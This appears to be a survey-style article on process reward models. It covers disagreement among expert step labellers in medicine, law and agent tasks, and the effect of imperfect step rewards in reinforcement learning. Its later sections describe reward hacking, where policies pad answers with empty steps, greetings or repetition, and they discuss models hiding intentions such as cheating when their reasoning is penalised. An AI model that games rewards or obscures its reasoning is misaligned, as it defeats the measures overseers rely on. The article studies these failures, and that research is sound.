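A reviewer can check step 1 against the checklist, step 3 by arithmetic and step 4 against the usual rule for using the score. Step 2 is a judgement that the checklist leaves to the doctor, so two careful doctors can disagree about it. One accepts it because sudden pain and a fast heart rate fit a clot. The other rejects it because inflammation around the lungs after a viral infection causes the same pain and seems more likely to her. If she is right, the total is only 1.5, and the usual next step is a blood test.

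The scan would not settle the dispute, because even if it shows a clot, a clot may not have been the most likely explanation given the evidence available beforehand.

The labelling convention also affects how much the two doctors' labels differ. If every step derived from a mistake counts as wrong, the second doctor rejects steps 2, 3 and 4, and the doctors agree on only one of the four labels. If they judge each step by its own premises, they agree on three.

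### Separating facts from inferences

*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) introduced REVEAL, a dataset of 1,226 step-by-step answers to general-knowledge questions. Annotators first decided whether each step stated a fact, drew an inference or did both. They compared the facts with up to three paragraphs from Wikipedia. In a separate task, they judged the inferences, assuming that all the stated facts were true.

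In one example, an answer gives the population of Texas as 39.53 million and California's as 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more people. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the conclusion follows from the figures given. A single label for the conclusion would have to ignore either the wrong figure or the correct inference.

The factual labels record whether the retrieved paragraphs support a step, and a true step may lack that support. The paragraphs neither supported nor contradicted 38.6% of the factual steps. The researchers examined 40 of these and found that 21 were true. For 13 of the 21, the paragraphs were relevant, but a reader needed further knowledge, such as which football teams play in Spain's La Liga, to confirm the claim.

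Five annotators labelled each item. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa that can handle more than two annotators), was 0.49 for facts and 0.46 for inferences. Both questions were evidently still hard to answer when asked separately.

Jacovi and colleagues examined why annotators disagreed about the most disputed steps. Disputes about facts most often involved general knowledge missing from the paragraphs (26%) or the boundaries between labels such as "fully" and "partially" supported (24%). Disputes about inferences most often involved calculations or units (42%), unclear references (31%) or an invalid inference in an earlier step (29%). A dispute could have several causes. The researchers think clearer instructions and annotators with subject knowledge would have prevented some of these disputes.

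Science problems are closer to mathematics because they usually have known answers. *ProJudge* (Ai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) contains 50,118 step labels on solutions to problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Six annotators with reference solutions marked whether each step was correct. For each wrong step, they chose one of seven error types and explained the mistake. The researchers had some solutions labelled twice to measure agreement but do not report the result. They sent solutions with large discrepancies back for relabelling and discussed hard cases in meetings, so the final labels do not show which steps were disputed.

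GPT-4o, the best of the untrained judges, judged 85.1% of steps correctly. But only about 22% of the steps were wrong, so a judge that accepted every step would have scored about 78%. GPT-4o named the right error type for 45% of the wrong steps, but for only 16% of those caused by missing or misapplied knowledge. These knowledge errors were more prominent in biology and chemistry.

### Medicine

In medicine, a step can be wrong because of what it leaves out. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines 14 types of clinical error, including a missing safety check, advice that ignores the patient's circumstances and too narrow a list of possible diagnoses. Language models inserted such errors into sound reasoning, and 86 physicians reviewed the results. In one case, the altered reasoning includes a made-up blood test result, relies on it in later steps and still reaches the correct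 diagnosis.

Two physicians independently labelled 5,763 steps and agreed on 84.7% of them, with a kappa of 0.69. Agreement may be lower on mistakes a model makes naturally than on the inserted mistakes in these steps.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter PRM on 6,870 other questions from the same collection. It flagged 97.5% of the steps with altered numbers, but only 68.8% of those missing a safety check and 53.4% of those missing a prerequisite. An omission may leave no false sentence for a verifier to find, as with a missing case in a mathematical proof.

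The physicians' review improved the labels. A PRM trained without it caught a share of the wrong steps that was about 6.6 percentage points lower, and raised false alarms in 5.6% of the sound solutions, compared with 2.1% when the review was included.

### Law

Agreement figures for legal reasoning are hard to compare because many projects label the kind of argument or the presence of a step, not whether the step is correct. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) used three annotators to assess model-written reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The annotators agreed 97% of the time on whether a required step was present, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.14.

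Both figures can be right because nearly every step was present. If two annotators each mark 98% of steps as present, they will agree on about 96% by chance, so 97% agreement is only slightly better than chance. The annotators also rated how thoroughly the model had carried out each step, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but alpha was 0.09, which the paper attributes to the narrow range of ratings. With so few poor steps in the sample, neither result shows much about how well the annotators would agree on a poor step.

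More experience does not necessarily bring more agreement. *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (2024) asked three groups to identify issues in contracts. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency within a group, was 0.72 for senior lawyers, 0.77 for junior lawyers and 1 for staff at outsourcing firms. The outsourced staff gave identical answers, perhaps because they followed a simpler rule. Their agreement does not show that they were right more often than the senior lawyers.

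In *A Law Reasoning Benchmark for LLM with Tree-Organized Structures* (2025), annotators mapped how the evidence in a case supports the facts to be proved. Each annotation took 55 minutes to make and 20 minutes to verify. The paper reports correlations between annotators above 0.93 after review. A correlation can be high even if one annotator is consistently stricter than another, so these figures are weaker evidence of agreement than they look.

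A project can also ask lawyers a narrower question. For *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), seven licensed Korean lawyers checked whether model-written answers covered each of 300 legal issues and predicted the correct conclusion on it. This gives the lawyers something definite to check, but if the "correct" conclusion is whatever the court decided, a well-argued step towards the opposite conclusion fails, even if another judge would have accepted it.

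### When a step is an action

For a software agent, a step is usually an action, such as searching for a file or booking a flight. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a verifier can choose between two possible actions, given the user's request and everything the agent has done so far. The benchmark has 984 pairs of actions.

One method of labeling actions followed a reference solution to a certain point and had a model propose the next action. If the proposal differed in substance from the reference, it was labeled "incorrect". In the other method, an agent attempted the whole task. If it failed, a language model identified the first wrong action and wrote a replacement.

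The first method can reject a good action, because a task may have several valid solutions. An agent can check a traveller's calendar before looking up flights, for instance, or afterwards. To remove such cases, the researchers had GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 each judge whether the "correct" action in each pair was strictly better than the other. They kept the pair if all three models judged that it was and discarded it if none did. People reviewed some of the pairs on which the models split. In a random sample of 100 pairs that had passed the models' check, human judgements matched the labels 96% of the time.

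That result is good evidence that most of the labels are reasonable. Given a sample of 100, the true rate is roughly 90% to 98%, so people might dispute the labels on about 20 to 100 of the 984 pairs. But the sample doesn't measure how many good pairs the models threw out, or how often two people would agree. It also covers only which of two actions is better, so the preferred action could still be poor, or worse than a third option.

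One part of the benchmark seems to need a closer look. On the pairs from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use, GPT-5 chose the labelled action only 44.1% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 45.9%, both worse than guessing, even though both models had voted on the labels. Their choices may have changed with the wording of the question, or many of these pairs may have had split votes. A small PRM trained on other pairs from the same source scored 86.4%, so the labels seem to follow a consistent rule, even if general models do not follow it.

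One of these pairs illustrates such a rule. A user asks an agent to copy some files into a backup folder. The rejected action gives the copy command each file's full path, which would work on an ordinary computer. In this environment, however, the command accepts only files in the current folder, so the agent has to change folders first. An expert programmer who had not read the tool's description could easily label the rejected action correct.

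Code can be tested automatically, but tests usually check the finished program, and a sensible edit may break the program until the next edit repairs it. Labels can also be wrong even with automatic tests. Reviewers corrected about 10% of the step labels they checked in the software-testing dataset from the previous section.

Success is a poor guide to whether an action was wise. An agent that deletes the original files before checking the backup may complete the task without losing anything. One careful reviewer would still reject the deletion, but another might accept it if the files were easy to replace. The label depends on how much risk the user would tolerate.

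### Do verifiers trained on mathematics work elsewhere?

*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang et al., 2025) tested mathematical PRMs on multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 16 solutions to each question, and the PRMs' scores weighted the votes for each answer. The table shows the gain over ordinary majority voting, in percentage points.

| Subject | Majority voting | Gain with Math-Shepherd's PRM | Gain with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM |
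|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40% | +1.73 | +4.80 |
| Physics | 58.53% | +3.34 | +2.94 |
| Chemistry | 58.67% | +1.46 | +2.00 |
| Biology | 75.38% | 0.00 | +0.31 |
| Law | 35.93% | +1.31 | +0.35 |
| Philosophy | 44.83% | −0.13 | +0.34 |

The PRMs helped in subjects that involve calculation and did little elsewhere. Each subject had at most 150 questions, so the Qwen PRM's gains in biology, law and philosophy each amount to less than one question.

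Zeng and colleagues then trained a PRM, VersaPRM, on 84,098 solutions from all 14 subjects. In their main comparison for law, VersaPRM beat majority voting by 7.9%, compared with 1.3% for the Qwen PRM. Variety in the training data helped. A PRM trained on a random selection of the solutions did better, even on mathematics, than one trained on the same number of mathematical solutions.

Llama 3.1 70B labelled the steps, using a prompt that contained the correct answer and definitions of good, acceptable and bad steps. In a manual check, the researchers agreed with 83% of its verdicts on solutions it had accepted and 70% on those it had rejected. They estimate that about 75% of the solutions have correct labels, compared with about 80% for PRM800K. The PRM800K figure comes from a GitHub discussion, not a published audit. When they removed both the definitions and the answer from the prompt,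 agreement on the accepted solutions fell to 7%. The test does not show which of the two mattered more, but a labeller that depends heavily on the answer may be checking the outcome more than the steps.

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) later found that step labels lost their advantage outside mathematics. The study compared PRMs and ORMs with the same base models and training questions. In mathematics, with PRM800K's human labels, an ordinary PRM beat an ordinary ORM, but across the 14 subjects, with labels generated automatically by Llama, the two performed about equally well. The most reliable verifier overall was an ORM that wrote an analysis before judging the final answer.

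Lee and colleagues blame noisy step labels, as well as long solutions, because more steps give a PRM more chances to reject a sound one. When they added random errors to PRM800K's labels, the ordinary PRM's accuracy fell sharply. This supports their explanation, but both the label source and the subject matter changed in the comparison across subjects, so a PRM trained on expert labels in law or medicine might keep its advantage.

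Another part of their evidence is weaker. They report that PRMs did badly on ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. But the test counted a verdict as correct if it matched whether the final answer was right, so it marked a PRM wrong for finding the mistake and rejecting the solution.

PRMs trained on mathematics also did poorly when tested on finding errors in other fields. On MedPRMBench, the best mathematical PRM flagged only 31.7% of the wrong steps. On ToolPRMBench, Math-Shepherd's PRM chose the right action 50.9% of the time, no better than guessing.

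Transfer from medicine to mathematics can work better than the reverse. The medical PRM scored 55.3 on ProcessBench without any mathematical step labels, close to the 56.5 of a PRM trained on PRM800K. Its base model, Qwen3-8B, scored 10.8. But when Zheng, Wang and colleagues trained a Llama model on the same data, it scored only 25.2, although it did slightly better than the Qwen model on medicine. The medical labels may have taught the Qwen model to use mathematical knowledge it already had.

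*ContextPRM* (2025) tries to improve transfer by training a PRM to judge whether each step is coherent with those before it, instead of whether it is correct in a particular field. The paper reports consistent gains in choosing answers outside mathematics. But coherence cannot replace factual checking, since the conclusion about Texas is coherent with the false population figure before it.

### What to do when reviewers still disagree

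One option is to discard disputed cases, as ProcessBench does. MedPRMBench uses an unusual version of this rule. It adopted a physician's correction to a label only if at least two of three language models supported it, and it dropped the 1,600 of about 15,000 candidates that failed this test. The rule catches some physicians' mistakes, but it also removes cases where a physician saw something the models missed, which are especially useful for testing a verifier. Jacovi and colleagues instead published the 18% of answers with the most disputed steps as a separate set.

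A majority vote keeps every case in the dataset but hides how close the vote was. If three of five doctors accept step 2 of a diagnosis, it gets the same label as the arithmetic in step 3, which all five accept. A senior reviewer can decide instead. In *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025), an arbiter chose among the annotators' labels after consulting the guidelines and theories of legal argument. Arbitration can correct a mistake that most annotators made, but in a genuine dispute it records one more person's opinion.

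The third option is to keep the distribution of labels. With three of five doctors in favour, the training target for step 2 would be 0.6. The usual cross-entropy loss is then smallest when the PRM's score is 0.6, whereas a majority label would push the score towards 1. The target describes the doctors' opinions, unlike a Monte Carlo label of 0.6, which describes how often a policy succeeds. But five opinions give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 0.22, and the target doesn't show whether the two dissenting doctors judged the step differently or misread the case. REVEAL includes each annotator's written reasons, which help distinguish the two. *Mining Legal Arguments in Court Decisions* (2022) provides both an expert's merged labels and the original ones.

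Written criteria can prevent some disputes. The law students who labelled styles of judicial reasoning for *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (2023) needed weeks to become consistent, and their agreement improved after they received a chart that broke each decision into guided questions. *FaithMed* (2026) matches its criteria to what a medical agent is doing, judging searches by how well they gather evidence and later steps by how well they assess and apply it. It then compares each step with others from similar situations, so it does not need a single correct action.

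*Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that medical verifiers also need access to authoritative clinical evidence. This would help with step 1 of the diagnosis, which a verifier can look up, but much less with step 2. A hospital could make its reviewers' labels agree by instructing them to treat a recent cold as the more likely explanation, but if a patient did have a clot, the reviewers would all reject the step that led to the scan.

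Criteria work best for questions that a profession has already settled, such as which safety checks a prescription requires. For other judgements, keeping each expert's label and reasons preserves the most information. A test set could then score verifiers only on the settled steps and use the disputed ones to check whether verifiers express doubt.

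## What happens when models are trained on imperfect step rewards?

A verifier trained on some wrong labels can still be useful for ranking a few solutions, yet ruin a model trained to maximize its scores. When the verifier ranks existing solutions, a flaw in it matters only if one of them happens to exploit it. Reinforcement learning makes the policy write more of whatever scored well, which pushes it toward solutions that exploit the verifier's flaws.

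Suppose a verifier gives its highest score to one kind of empty solution, which the policy writes once in 10,000 attempts. With best-of-8 sampling, such a solution appears for fewer than one problem in 1,000. But suppose each round of training doubles its odds relative to everything else the policy writes. It then makes up about 9% of the policy's solutions after 10 rounds and 99% after 20. Raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

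Developers usually add a penalty, with weight β, for drifting away from the starting model. In theory, fully optimising a reward R with this penalty multiplies each solution's starting probability by exp(R/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With β = 0.1, a solution that scores one point more than the others has its probability multiplied by about 22,000 relative to theirs. This would raise the empty solution's probability from 0.01% to 69%.

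### Why adding up step scores rewards padding

Users typically rank solutions by multiplying the step scores or taking the lowest, while reinforcement learning normally adds rewards up. The table compares these rules for a correct four-step solution with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.95, and a wrong one with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.20 and 0.30. The last row adds three empty steps to the wrong solution, such as "Let us proceed carefully", which the verifier scores at 0.97 each because they contain no error. The total includes one extra point for a correct final answer.

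| Solution | Total reward | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 4.70 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Wrong answer | 2.35 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Wrong answer with three empty steps | 5.26 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The verifier's scores for the individual steps are all sensible, and both ranking rules put the correct solution far ahead. But when the step scores are summed, three empty steps add more reward than solving the problem, and the policy can always add more of them.

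In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on MATH problems with a reward for right answers, then tried adding scores from an ORM or from a PRM trained on rollout labels. The ORM made little difference, probably because the training already used the true outcome that an ORM predicts. With the PRM, accuracy fell and the model filled its solutions with short, useless steps.

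In one example, the policy had to find the tenth term of a sequence. Its solution began with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which the PRM scored above 0.9, and later steps were just an emoji or the word "nothing". The total reward was 146.42. A step can score at most 1, so the solution must have had at least 147 steps. The PRM correctly gave "nothing" a low score, 0.13, but even a low positive score adds to the total.

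Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs. "Clip" subtracts a threshold η from each score and caps the result at zero:

reward = min(score − η, 0)

With η = 0.9, the steps of the right solution in the table earn 0, those of the wrong one earn −1.3, and the empty steps add nothing. As a side effect, shorter solutions have fewer chances to lose points. "Delta" uses the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps. In the sum of these differences, the middle scores cancel, so extra steps cannot raise the total without limit. Both fixes stabilised training in tests on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

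### DeepSeek's reasons for not using PRMs

In January 2025, DeepSeek showed how far a model could get without step rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model, R1-Zero, whose training rewarded only right answers and the required format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The paper lists PRMs among the team's unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons:

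- It is hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from models may not be good enough, and labels from people do not scale.
- A learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes computation and complicates the whole process.

DeepSeek found process reward models good at reranking solutions and guiding searches, but of limited benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning given the extra computation they required. DeepSeek gives no figures for these experiments, and cautions that a failed attempt does not show that the approach cannot work.

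The problem of defining a step gets worse during training, because the policy determines where its steps end. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of its method that penalised solutions with more steps, and the policy learned to put everything into one very long step. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports splitting reasoning by sentences, line breaks and explicit tags, and scoring the steps with a language-model judge, rules for checking intermediate values, and measures of the model's uncertainty. None of these designs gave a useful training signal for any of three model sizes on either of two datasets. Where a plausible reward existed, it differed between linear algebra and logic.

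DeepSeek's doubts about labels fit the evidence from the time. The experts who labeled ProcessBench often disagreed about where a solution first went wrong, and rollout labels often conflicted with human ones. This objection has weakened as judges have improved. Later in 2025, DeepSeek itself used a learned verifier to train a proof generator in DeepSeekMath-V2.

The claim that hacking is inevitable is harder to assess. DeepSeek had some experience of hacking with a different learned reward, which scored general answers by human preference. It used this reward for only the last 400 of 1,700 training steps in R1's final stage, because longer use risked hacking. Whether a step reward is hacked in the same way depends on how the developer combines the step scores, whether the reward model changes during training, and whether the policy also learns from real answers.

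### Crediting the weakest step

Cheng and colleagues attribute most of the trouble to summing the step rewards. Their method, PURE, values a solution by its worst step. Every step up to and including the worst one receives that step's score, and every later step receives 0.

Suppose a PRM that gives negative scores to wrong steps rates four steps at 0.8, 0.9, −0.5 and 0.7. The usual method credits each step with its own score plus all later ones, and PURE credits it with the minimum. (Both methods then subtract a baseline, which the table leaves out.)

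| Step | Score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.9 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.5 |
| 3 (wrong) | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

When step rewards are summed, even the wrong step earns positive credit because a good-looking step follows it. Adding empty steps at the end would raise that credit further but would not change the minimum reward.

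Using the minimum step reward gives up much of the intended benefit of step rewards. Good steps before a mistake get the same low credit as the mistake, much as they would under outcome supervision. A model that corrects a mistake also gets no credit for the correction. In practice, Cheng and colleagues soften the rule by weighting the step scores so that the lowest count most.

They trained a PRM on PRM800K, then used it to train three models on about 8,000 MATH problems. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematical benchmarks. In the last column, the models were also rewarded for correct answers on a tenth of the problems.

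| Model | Before training | Answers only | PRM only | PRM and 10% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |

When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained using the sum of step rewards instead of the minimum, training collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, average accuracy had fallen to around 30%, lower than before training. In one example of this failure, the model learned to write introductory thinking, which scored well, and to avoid calculations where it might make a mistake.

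Using the minimum delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. In the PRM-only run, the share of correct answers dropped sharply at step 270 while the PRM's reward kept rising. The policy had learned to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing. This type of PRM scores each step without the later steps as input, so its score for a harmless opening does not depend on whether a solution follows. Every PRM-only run ended in hacking. The PRM-only accuracies in the table come from each run's best checkpoint, and a developer needs an independent check of accuracy to know when to stop training.

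Adding real answers for about 800 problems kept training stable and gave the best results for all three models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored five points higher than it did with answers alone, but this lead is less reliable than it looks because 4.5 points come from one benchmark, AMC23, where the two versions differ by nine questions out of 40. The other two models had smaller leads, spread over more benchmarks.

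Answer checks can also reward flawed responses. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step rewards in the mixed version, training collapsed at step 365. The policy had begun to produce long, repetitive responses that still ended in right answers. The answer check rewarded these responses and the PRM did not penalize them, so repetition came to dominate within five updates. Marking such responses as wrong did not help much, because the policy learned forms of repetition that the detector missed. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), also lists right answers reached through wrong steps as a common form of reward hacking.

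### Updating the reward model during training

PRIME, the method of Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, leaves the sum in place and keeps changing the reward model. It uses an implicit PRM, which derives scores for parts of a solution from a model trained only on outcomes. The policy and the PRM start as copies of the same model, and each round of training works as follows:

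1. The policy writes several solutions to each problem, and a program checks the answers.
2. The researchers drop problems that the policy finds too easy or too hard.
3. The PRM trains on these new solutions and their outcomes.
4. The PRM scores every token, and the policy trains on a combination of these scores and the outcomes.

If the policy starts producing padding that scores well but leads to wrong answers, the PRM is then trained on those solutions as failures, and its scores for them should fall. Scoring tokens also avoids having to define a step. But the PRM learns only from outcomes, so the updates don't stop it from rewarding false reasoning that reaches the right answer.

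Cui and colleagues used PRIME to train a model based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks and two programming benchmarks. After 240 training steps, PRIME averaged 41.0%, up from 28.8% at the start. They report an average of 36.9% for training on outcomes alone, but the seven scores they list for it average 38.1%, so PRIME's lead may be 2.9 points instead of 4.1. Comparing the methods at a single checkpoint is also unreliable, because PRIME's average was 36.8% after 80 steps and 36.5% after 160 before it rose to 41.0%.

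The comparison gave both methods the same number of training steps, but PRIME also has to run and train a second model. Suppose this adds 30% to the compute for each step, which is roughly what another kind of auxiliary model added to the main training compute in Cheng and colleagues' tests. PRIME's 240 steps would then use as much compute as 312 steps of ordinary training. Cheng and colleagues' claim that their PRM reaches the same accuracy in 30% of the training steps also doesn't account for the extra compute per step, or for the cost of PRM800K's human labels.

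More recent work does not show whether step rewards are worth the extra computation. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) reports that PRIME raised a model's average from 23.3% to 36.0%, but that gain combines the effects of the step scores and the outcome rewards. The paper argues that PRIME's scores are only as good as a reward model that has to learn while the policy trains, so it extracts token scores from an existing PRM instead. This avoids training a second model, but the PRM stays fixed, which gives the policy more time to exploit it. In Gan and colleagues' experiments, a PRM improved on ordinary answer checks only when trained on both step and outcome labels. A fair test would give the outcome-only run the same total computation as the step-reward run, including the computation used to label the steps and train the PRM.

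### What wrong labels do to training

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) measured how wrong labels affect a policy. They studied only wrong final answers, so their figures do not show how much a wrong step label harms the policy. They say that future work could test process rewards.

Earlier researchers had claimed that a model could learn almost as well from entirely wrong answers as from right ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked the dataset behind that claim and found that about 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had not recognised a right answer in a different format. They removed these answers and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mixtures of right and wrong ones. Accuracy fell by 1.5% with 10% wrong answers and by 9.8% when all were wrong.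 With half the answers wrong, five training methods meant to improve stability or cope with noise still scored 3.1% to 7.3% below standard training on clean data.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B had produced the wrong answers itself, so the policy could easily reproduce them. It earned a 149% higher average reward on the wrong answers than on the right ones, and became more confident in its existing mistakes instead of exploring alternatives. Step labels could create a similar loop if the policy and the labeller make the same mistakes. A labeller that accepts a false identity would reward the policy for using it, so the policy would use it more often.

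Human labeling errors were also harmful. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 problems in a sample of 600 database-query problems. Five models had 5.7% to 12.1% lower accuracy when trained on the original sample than when trained on the corrected one.

If a dataset has a wrong answer to one problem, the policy can gain from that error only on that problem, and the correct answers to other problems counteract it. A PRM that overrates empty steps, by contrast, does so on every problem. The small 1.5% loss with 10% wrong answers is therefore weak evidence that a PRM that misjudges 10% of steps would do little harm. Scattered errors may largely average out, but if the errors share a pattern, the policy can learn it.

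### Rewarding reasoning that people endorse

The case for process supervision rests on safety as well as accuracy. Lightman and colleagues argued in 2023 that outcome supervision rewards whatever leads to a good result, so in the worst case a model learns to exploit the gap between the measured result and what people wanted. Process supervision instead rewards the model for following reasoning that people endorse, which should also make its reasoning easier to understand.

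Safety measures often make a model less capable, an effect known as an alignment tax. Lightman and colleagues wrote that process supervision had a negative alignment tax, since their PRM also chose more right answers than their ORM did. But they measured this by ranking solutions from a fixed model and did not train a policy with the PRM. The padding and the birthday greetings appeared when other researchers trained policies with PRMs. These failures show that a PRM's score is a proxy for what people endorse, and a policy can exploit it just as it can exploit an outcome reward.

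A different problem arises with models that reason privately before they answer. Overseers can read this reasoning to see what a model is trying to do, such as whether it intends to cheat on a test. If training penalises reasoning that looks bad, the model may stop reasoning badly, or it may carry on and write something that looks better, which earns the same reward. Overseers are then worse off than before, because they can no longer see evidence of the behaviour in the reasoning.

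OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) lists hiding the chain of thought from automated graders as one of the company's practices. When DeepSeek trained R1, its helpfulness grader saw only the final summary, to limit interference with the reasoning, but its safety grader also read the reasoning. DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language, which made the text more readable but slightly lowered performance.

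The worry applies much less to a proof that a model submits for checking. A reader can tell from the text whether the argument holds, however the model arrived at it, so the model can leave out its false starts without hiding anything the reader needs. Private reasoning, by contrast, is useful to an overseer only if it reflects what the model is doing, and a polished version may not.

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues did not have to choose between grading a model's working and grading its submission, because their model's written solution was both. Reasoning models separate the two. A developer can reward the steps of the final proof, much as DeepSeekMath-V2 rewards whole proofs, and leave the working trace ungraded. But step rewards should help most with credit assignment in a long trace, so this choice gives up some of their expected benefit. It is also an incomplete safeguard, because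 the same model writes both texts and training on one could change the other. A step verifier can still check the trace for errors, provided that its scores are not used in training.
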